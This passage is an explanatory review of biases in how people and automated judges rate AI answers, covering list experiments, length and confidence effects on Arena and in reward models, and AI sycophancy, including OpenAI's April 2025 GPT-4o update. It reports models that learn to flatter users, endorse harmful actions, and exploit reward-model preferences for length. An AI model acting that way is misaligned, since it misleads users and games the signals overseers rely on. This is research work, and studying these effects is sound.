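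The harmless statements protect people by adding noise, which makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.04, so the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 38%. If all 2,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the interval would run from 28% to 32%. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

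An example from Kenya shows how much noise matters in list experiments. After the 2007 election, a survey added one of two statements to a list of ordinary campaign experiences, either that the respondent had received money from a party or politician or that they had voted for one because of such money. The published counts imply that roughly 20% had received money and 23% had let it decide their vote. The true second figure can't be higher than the first, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. Even so, the list experiment found clearly more people whose vote had been bought than a direct question did.

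The method assumes that people count honestly and that the sensitive statement doesn't change how they count the others. It also doesn't protect someone to whom every statement applies, because a count of four out of four shows that the sensitive one applies to them.

Randomised response uses chance to protect respondents' privacy. In one version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore reveals little about any one person. About half of the respondents will say "yes" because of the coin, so if 65% say "yes", the other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully. The true share is therefore about 15/50, or 30%. Respondents have to trust the procedure and follow it, even when that means saying "yes" to something embarrassing that isn't true.

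### How much people conceal

Blair and colleagues combined 264 list experiments on sensitive subjects and compared each result with the answer to a direct question. The table shows the average difference for several subjects. A negative number means that fewer people admitted to something when asked directly.

| Subject | Expected error in direct answers | Direct answer minus list estimate, in points | Studies |
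|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too few admit it | −8 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Too many claim it | +7 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few admit it | +4 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few admit it | −1 | 12 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Too few admit it | −8 | 13 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Too many claim it | +14 | 21 |

Concealment was usually smaller than 10 points. The researchers were surprised that people admitted to about as much prejudice when asked directly as they did in a list. Either people were reporting their real views, or the list did not make them feel safe enough to do so. The results for voting were too uncertain to show whether the two ways of asking differed.

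Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only if they have someone in mind who might learn their answer, believe that this person or organisation prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer if they don't give it. All three conditions plausibly hold for questions about an authoritarian government, where the penalty may be prison. A Russian polling agency put support for President Vladimir Putin at 89%. Subtracting the average exaggeration of 14 points would still leave 75%, but the average may not apply to Russia, and some studies of authoritarian regimes have found gaps of more than 40 points.

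These comparisons are limited because in most cases nobody knows the true figure, and the list experiments are so noisy that they could miss small amounts of concealment. According to the paper's *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is likely to be more accurate than a direct question only if concealment exceeds 5.6 points. More than a third of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. List experiments also detect only concealment, so they miss the influence of neighbours who have really changed someone's mind, because that person will give the same answer either way.

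### Labels suggested by an AI model

An AI model's answers can also influence people's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied annotators, who label texts for researchers or AI developers. They recruited 410 online workers. Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

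Among workers who saw no suggestions, majorities of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had proposed. Among workers who saw GPT-4's proposals, majorities chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. One version in this range openly described the suggestions as coming from AI. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, compared with 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

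Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident about their answers, but they weren't faster and did no better on comprehension questions. They had little reason to fear a model's disapproval. They may have learned from the model, used its labels as a convenient starting point, or assumed that the researchers wanted them to accept the suggestions. Nobody was shown deliberately wrong labels, so we can't tell from this experiment whether workers would have rejected bad advice. The task was also ambiguous by design, and experts might be harder to sway.

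The shift made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with those chosen by a majority of workers, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels and penalises wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, although its labels were the same in both cases.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to show about why people got vaccinated. Majorities applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them, which moved it from the rarest of the personal motives to a tie for second place.

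## Do people who rate AI answers favour long and confident ones?

A resident asks two AI models whether charging drivers would cut traffic, and she picks a page-long answer over a one-paragraph answer. If she wanted the extra detail, her choice accurately reflects her preference. But if she had no time to check either answer and took length as a sign of careful work, she was guessing at quality, and that guess will often be wrong when the longer answer is padded.

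A rater who prefers whichever answer appears first violates invariance, but one who prefers long answers, headings or a confident tone does not, because these features are part of the answer itself. They mislead only when a rater uses them as a substitute for something harder to check, such as whether the answer is true. Votes alone can't show how often this happens, because thorough answers tend to be both longer and better. Experiments that change an answer's length or tone without changing its quality are more informative.

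### Style and strength on a public leaderboard

Raters choose longer answers more often than shorter ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages. They checked facts when necessary, wrote down their reasons and spent about 12 minutes on each pair. On average, they picked the longer answer 60.2% of the time.

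The best-known comparisons of this kind come from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength score. A model that wins votes by writing at length gets the same score as one that wins as often by being right.

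Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding style to the equation:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a difference in style between their answers, such as in the number of headings, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning votes. The equation has the same form as the logistic choice rule, with style in place of the elicitation context.

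For length, Li and colleagues calculate z by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. They count length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. A difference of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, where one is twice as long as the other.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a sum of 0.41 in the brackets. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the difference in strength is 0.11, and A would win about 53% of the votes if both models wrote answers of the same length. On the real data, this adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard questions.

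*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the features analysed. It used a language model to classify each answer's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The table shows the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the feature is associated with winning.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
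| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Length matters far more than any other feature in the table, and its coefficient of 0.238 is about eight times that for headings. The coefficients apply to normalised differences in style, so they show which features matter most, but the figure for length does not mean that longer answers win 24% more often.

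Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the models to insult them for fun, and preferred the model that did it better.

These win rates do not account for the possibility that cheerful answers are also long. When Chen and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, the coefficient for a positive tone was 0.015; without those controls, it rose to 0.026. Some of the apparent preference for cheerful answers is probably a preference for the length and heavy formatting that tend to come with them.

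The coefficient for length has the same weakness. A model that works through a hard problem step by step will write a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The equation has no term for correctness, so it may attribute to length the votes that the model won by being thorough, and underestimate the model's strength. Both teams acknowledge that their analyses are observational and cannot rule this out. The adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if the answers matched in style, which is not quite the same as ranking the models by substance.

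### When the weaker answer is the longer one

Legal expertise might help people judge an answer without being swayed by its length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, AI answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting questions for potential jurors. They mainly wanted to find out whether experts recognise quality better by comparing two answers or by scoring each against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached.

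The researchers needed a standard to compare the lawyers with, so they told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level in six respects, including depth and precision. Each lawyer used only one method on each task.

| | Comparing two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the intended better answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
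| Average correlation with the intended order of the three levels | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons were faster and agreed much better with the intended order. The correlation is higher than you might expect from the first row because it combines many lawyers' judgments on each task, which averages out their individual errors. The rubrics did little to separate the levels. On about three-quarters of the comparisons between individual criteria, the better and worse answers received the same number of points.

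But the answer that the researchers intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order much more often than the lawyers did, so the lawyers were clearly not just choosing by length. They were also not detectably more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was larger, picking the intended better one 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Still, we can't tell from these results how much of their success came from legal judgment and how much from a preference for longer answers.

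In a follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer. They kept each excellent answer and generated a longer version of the weaker one, keeping the difference in length about the same. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version would have about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, all of which they had seen in their original form.

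| Pair | Judgments | Excellent answer wins when longer | Excellent answer wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers went from choosing the excellent answer 70.3% of the time to choosing it 43.7% of the time. The logistic choice rule needs this kind of reversal to separate a preference from a pull in one direction. In log-odds, the two percentages are +0.86 and −0.25. Their average, 0.30, is the advantage of the excellent answers apart from length, and half the gap between them, 0.56, is the pull of length. That pull is smaller than the 0.9 difference between "forbid" and "allow" in Rugg's experiment, but large enough to outweigh the quality that the researchers had tried to build in.

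Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation in percentage points. The excellent answers originally won 20.3 points more often than the 50% expected by chance. Length accounted for 13.3 points of that lead, or about 66%, and everything else accounted for the other 7.0. With only twelve lawyers, the estimate is rough, and the data are consistent with a share anywhere from about 43% to 94%.

Both calculations assume that the reversal changed nothing but length, which is unlikely. A model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 may add useful analysis, such as more exceptions and fuller reasons, and the lawyers may then have been right to change their minds. It may also pad the answer with repetition, in which case the lawyers favoured length despite worse content and the calculations understate the effect of length. Nobody measured the quality of the new answers independently. The experiment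 therefore shows that making an answer longer can change experts' choices, but not how often those choices were mistakes.

### Which features predict a rater's choice?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the relevant features in the data, so researchers don't have to decide in advance to look for effects such as those of length or tone. They applied it to seven widely used collections of comparisons, after filtering out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems.

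The researchers first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct these differences from a limited set of features. They allow 32 features for each collection, but only about four are active in a typical pair. This restriction makes each feature more likely to correspond to something a person would recognise, such as the use of emojis.

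Next, a language model describes how the answers differ in five pairs where a feature is especially strong. A second model uses the description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop any feature that the labels don't match. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

The features predict raters' choices fairly well. Their improvement over guessing is about two-thirds that of a conventional reward model, and they have the advantage of being readable. One of the collections includes raters' own explanations, which the method never uses. These explanations matched at least one active feature in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for an equal number of randomly chosen inactive features.

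The table gives some of the results. LMArena contains votes from the Arena website, and HH-RLHF contains comparisons that Anthropic collected to make a model helpful and harmless. In PRISM, people talked to AI models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The Reddit collection uses votes from Reddit.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
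| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

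On LMArena, formatted answers did 19 points better even after adjusting for length, so length alone doesn't explain why raters choose them. In Community Alignment, another dataset, answers in paragraphs did 48 points worse than answers in bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters prefer paragraphs. For many people, formatting is probably a matter of taste rather than a shortcut for judging quality. An AI system trained on the average vote would give nearly a fifth of Community Alignment's raters the layout they like less.

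Whether raters favour confident answers depends on the dataset. Definite answers do better on Reddit and worse in PRISM, where people discussing abortion or religion seem to want a balanced answer but not a refusal to engage. Jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Raters on LMArena mostly vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe content, while those in HH-RLHF prefer the model to refuse violent and illegal requests. Developers often train one system on several datasets, and these opposing preferences may cancel out or have unexpected effects.

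The differences may not come from the raters, because the collections also differ in their topics, instructions and answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied in style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model told to express diverse values, so they varied more in content.

These results are correlations, and the descriptions can be misleading. The HH-RLHF feature combines honest uncertainty with dodging the question, so its 14-point penalty doesn't show that raters dislike an answer just for admitting doubt. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. The examples suggest these answers did worse because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model trained on these choices could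 still learn to give low scores to any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

### Do raters believe a confident answer?

Confidence can distort ratings more seriously than formatting, because it may stop raters noticing that an answer is false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using models available at the time. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively, as if they knew the subject very well, or cautiously and with uncertainty. One group of online workers scored the answers' overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated their assertiveness.

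The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The workers generally missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more in assertive answers. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Tone therefore misled the workers about which of these answers were more accurate. The main weakness is that the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers.

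Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but Hosking and colleagues leave open which causes which. They also gave workers some answers that belonged to a different question. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression apparently affected their judgments about specific faults. Similarly, people may find an answer more assertive because they already think it is good.

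The instructions also changed more than the tone. Telling a model to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When the researchers asked one cautious model how to make sloe gin, it described how to make ordinary gin instead. A low score for that answer would not show a bias against modesty. The researchers left refusals out when they compared error rates, but unhelpful answers like this one could still lower the quality scores.

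A larger experiment avoided this problem by attaching different confidence cues to the same answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot conversation about a physics problem, houseplant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which was a label, a percentage or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant".

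People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The confidence level, which the researchers assigned at random, therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. There was no sign that confidence had less effect when the answer was wrong.

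Both effects are small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is slightly more than the average effect of telling people what a researcher expects. This may be partly because people disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, and others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate.

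Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of cue no longer affected how much they trusted the chatbot, while correctness had a very large effect. This suggests that people used the cues as evidence, without any way of knowing they were arbitrary, and stopped relying on them when they had better evidence. Raters who train AI systems usually choose between answers without being told which is right.

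Other evidence suggests that sounding more confident does not always help. In an experiment for *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI answer. Low-confidence answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence answers contained phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence answers just stated the point.

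People moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale after a low-confidence answer, 15.6 after a medium-confidence one and 13.2 after a high-confidence one. Compared with low confidence, medium confidence also made people more likely to switch sides, but high confidence did not. Answers with more facts, statistics and citations were more persuasive than brief ones, which fits the view that people respond to a longer answer's content as well as its length.

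The experiment measured beliefs rather than ratings, and a person can find an answer convincing without preferring it to another. But the experiment helps explain why the results on confidence look inconsistent. Experiments comparing only hedged and emphatic answers can't show whether people reward emphasis or penalise hedges. When Wu and colleagues included a plain statement, it did best. People may well mark an answer down for expressing doubt without giving it extra credit for insisting it is right.

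A rater who can't check the facts can reasonably judge by tone if confident answers are usually more accurate. But this depends on the AI system expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and training on raters' choices may make it less likely to do so. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality scores. But the models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that RLHF was the cause.

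### Automated judges and human raters

Developers increasingly replace human raters with automated judges, language models that choose between two answers. On their own, findings about these judges are weak evidence about people, because a judge may exaggerate a human tendency or have one that people lack.

Automated judges can be sensitive to the length of an answer. In the AlpacaEval test, an automated judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used a version of GPT-4's ordinary answers as the baseline and gave the same model different instructions about length. Its answers won 22.9% of the time when they told it to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information, and 64.3% of the time when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

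To correct for this, they fitted an equation similar to Arena's, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and calculated how often the model would win. The range of win rates shrank from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. The concise answers still did worse than the ordinary ones, possibly because they left out something useful.

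The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. If people and the judge had favoured length equally, removing the effect of length from only one ranking should have moved the two apart. The increase suggests that the judge favoured length more than people did, although an increase of this size could be due to chance.

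Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar result when they compared twelve automated judges directly with people. On the same pairs of answers, people picked the longer one 60.2% of the time and the judges picked it 64.9% of the time on average. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than people did. When choosing on overall quality, judges and people picked the longer answer about equally often if the lengths were within 25% of each other, but judges picked it 9.1 percentage points more often if it was at least twice as long. The longer answers also differed in content, so this comparison measures the gap between judges and people, not the effect of length.

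### How training can magnify a preference for length

Reward models differ from automated judges because developers fit them to preference data, often from people. In *A Long Way to Go*, an early study of length in RLHF, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons between long answers to questions. During training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the reward model's scores rose. The researchers wanted to know how much of that rise came from the added length.

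Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into length bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, answers of the same length should have scored higher afterwards. On two of three datasets, they attributed 70% to 90% of the improvement to length. The share was even higher in the standard training run on WebGPT, where scores rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bands.

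Of those two datasets, only WebGPT had human judgments. A program generated the preferences in the other. On the third dataset, which used votes on technical questions, length accounted for just under half of the improvement.

The preferences in all three datasets leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but the scores from the reward model trained on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Length is easy to detect and can be compared in every pair of answers, whereas accuracy is hard to judge and raters often disagree about it. A reward model that has trouble learning what makes an answer accurate can still learn that longer answers are preferred slightly more often.

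Training then magnifies the pattern. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the longer one slightly higher. Training a system to maximise that score pushes it towards the longer answer every time, rather than 55% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also tried rewarding length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, automated judges preferred the resulting answers in 56% of comparisons with the original model's, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. A preference for length among the judges could explain this result, but when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than the ones from length-only training. Training for length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well as longer.

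More recent reward models can have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more correct. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a short correct answer (171 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy.

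An older model did little better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy, so a shorter wrong answer sometimes scored higher. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A wrong answer should not score higher than a correct one, even if a reader might well prefer the correct answer to be shorter.

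Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it began with "The answer is…" than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", although the hedge would have warned the user. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them by an average of 22.6%. The experiment did not include human raters, so it does not show whether the models learned this preference from people's choices, exaggerated a weaker human preference or picked it up elsewhere.

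Fein and colleagues reduced both problems without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, or on wordy and short ones, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that direction before the model calculated its score. The scores then depended less on length and hedging, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. The method did not work well for sycophancy, which seems harder to separate from the qualities that make an answer good.

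## Why do people give high ratings to AI answers that agree with them?

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is harder to measure than length because agreeing is often right. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a good answer confirms it. Agreement is sycophantic when the answer should have corrected the user's claim or warned them about their plan.

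Users' approval can make a model sycophantic. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he left a friend out of his birthday dinner, and asks if that was all right. He clicks thumbs-up if the reply says he did nothing wrong, and thumbs-down or nothing if it suggests an apology. The developer combines many such clicks with other measures of quality into a reward, and trains the model to produce replies that get a higher reward. If agreeable replies get more approval on average, the model learns to agree more, even with people who ought to apologise. The man clicks within seconds of the reply, so the reward doesn't include the effect on his friendship, which may take weeks to appear.

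Which reply earns the higher reward depends on how much weight users' clicks have. Suppose the developer's main measure of quality gives a frank reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70. Suppose also that 60% of users click to approve of the frank reply and 80% click to approve of the flattering one. The frank reply earns more (0.78 to 0.71) if clicks make up 10% of the reward, but the flattering reply earns more (0.74 to 0.72) if they make up 40%.

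### Do human ratings reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that people prefer AI answers that agree with them. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how each feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer, holding the other features constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices. But no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

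In another experiment, the user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, and online workers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain why they sometimes chose the false answer. They also could not look anything up, so they were probably persuaded by a well-written falsehood.

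A reward model can pass such mistakes on to the system it is used to train. Sharma and colleagues told a model to write sycophantic answers, generated 4,096 for each misconception and used the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers failed to correct the user. A perfect judge of truth would have cut that to about 25%, so there were often better answers among the 4,096. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose among ordinary answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

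*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates justified from unjustified agreement. It used an automated grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

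| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Part of the overall preference for agreement is therefore a preference for answers that confirm something true. The exception is Arena, where raters strongly favoured agreement with moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so an answer that sides with the user also sides with the rater. HH-RLHF's paid workers only had to imagine that the requests were theirs. That could explain the difference, although the topics and models also varied between the collections.

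Sycophancy also comes from sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After the models had learned from example answers, the largest increase was 14 points, in how often the OLMo 3 model sided with users' stated opinions. Most of that increase came after preference training, during a stage that rewards verifiable answers.

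These results make it unlikely that preference training created most of the sycophancy in those models. Human approval may still have contributed, because developers sometimes use existing models to write the example answers, and those models may already have learned to please raters. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the study does not test the effect of training on clicks from a company's own users.

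### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did train on such clicks. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, where a small number of users tried it so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because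 users seemed to like it.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The clicks were only one possible cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and in OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, much as in the example with the two weights. It had also seen that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found something similar in 14 models, where placing a profile of the user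 just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Because OpenAI made the changes together, we can't tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed.

User testing can miss a model's tendency to flatter. OpenAI's A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a test that counts them.

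### How much more do models agree than people?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared replies from 11 AI models with human replies to the same requests for personal advice. Most of the human replies were highly rated Reddit posts, and a few came from professional advice columnists. The researchers took the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's actions and measured the share that approved.

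They write that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title as the paper, gives the results for each model. People approved in 39% of cases and the models in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. That average is about 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* followed the paper's wording and described a model as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the reader's view. The Decoder read the paper's chart correctly, as 38 to 55 points above the human baseline.

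These percentages leave out replies that took no clear position, which made up about 70% of replies from both people and models. If we include them, using the preprint's counts, people explicitly approved in 12% of replies and disapproved in 19%, while the models approved in 25% and disapproved in 3%. The models approved about twice as often as people did, but the bigger difference was how rarely they disapproved.

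Popular Reddit replies may be blunter than what a friend would say, so Cheng and colleagues also tested harder cases. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community decided they were. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions such as lying and forging a signature, again counting only replies that took a clear position. The researchers tested the models in 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

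### What agreement does to the user

The same article reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, such as one caused by leaving somebody out, with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the rest.

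Participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, a drop of 10%. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Willingness to make amends fell by 28% in one and 21% in the other. When these participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read the agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

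Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot, even though it made people less willing to apologise. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who looked only at these ratings would keep the agreeable version.

The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, so the ratings may reflect users' dislike of being condemned as much as their love of being praised. For the live conversations, the researchers chose conflicts where either side could have a reasonable case, so some users may have been right not to apologise. In those cases, the chatbot that condemned them gave the worse advice.

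Another of the experiments shows that people can rate a reply higher without being more influenced by it. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. These participants trusted the writer more and rated the replies higher, but the agreeable reply swayed people just as much when they thought it came from a machine.

### Do people want as much agreement as possible?

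If approval always rose with agreement, companies that sought approval would make their models more and more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether approval does rise with agreement, using 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Each person did ten of the tasks. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or went straight to their decision. Some chats used an ordinary model and others used a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

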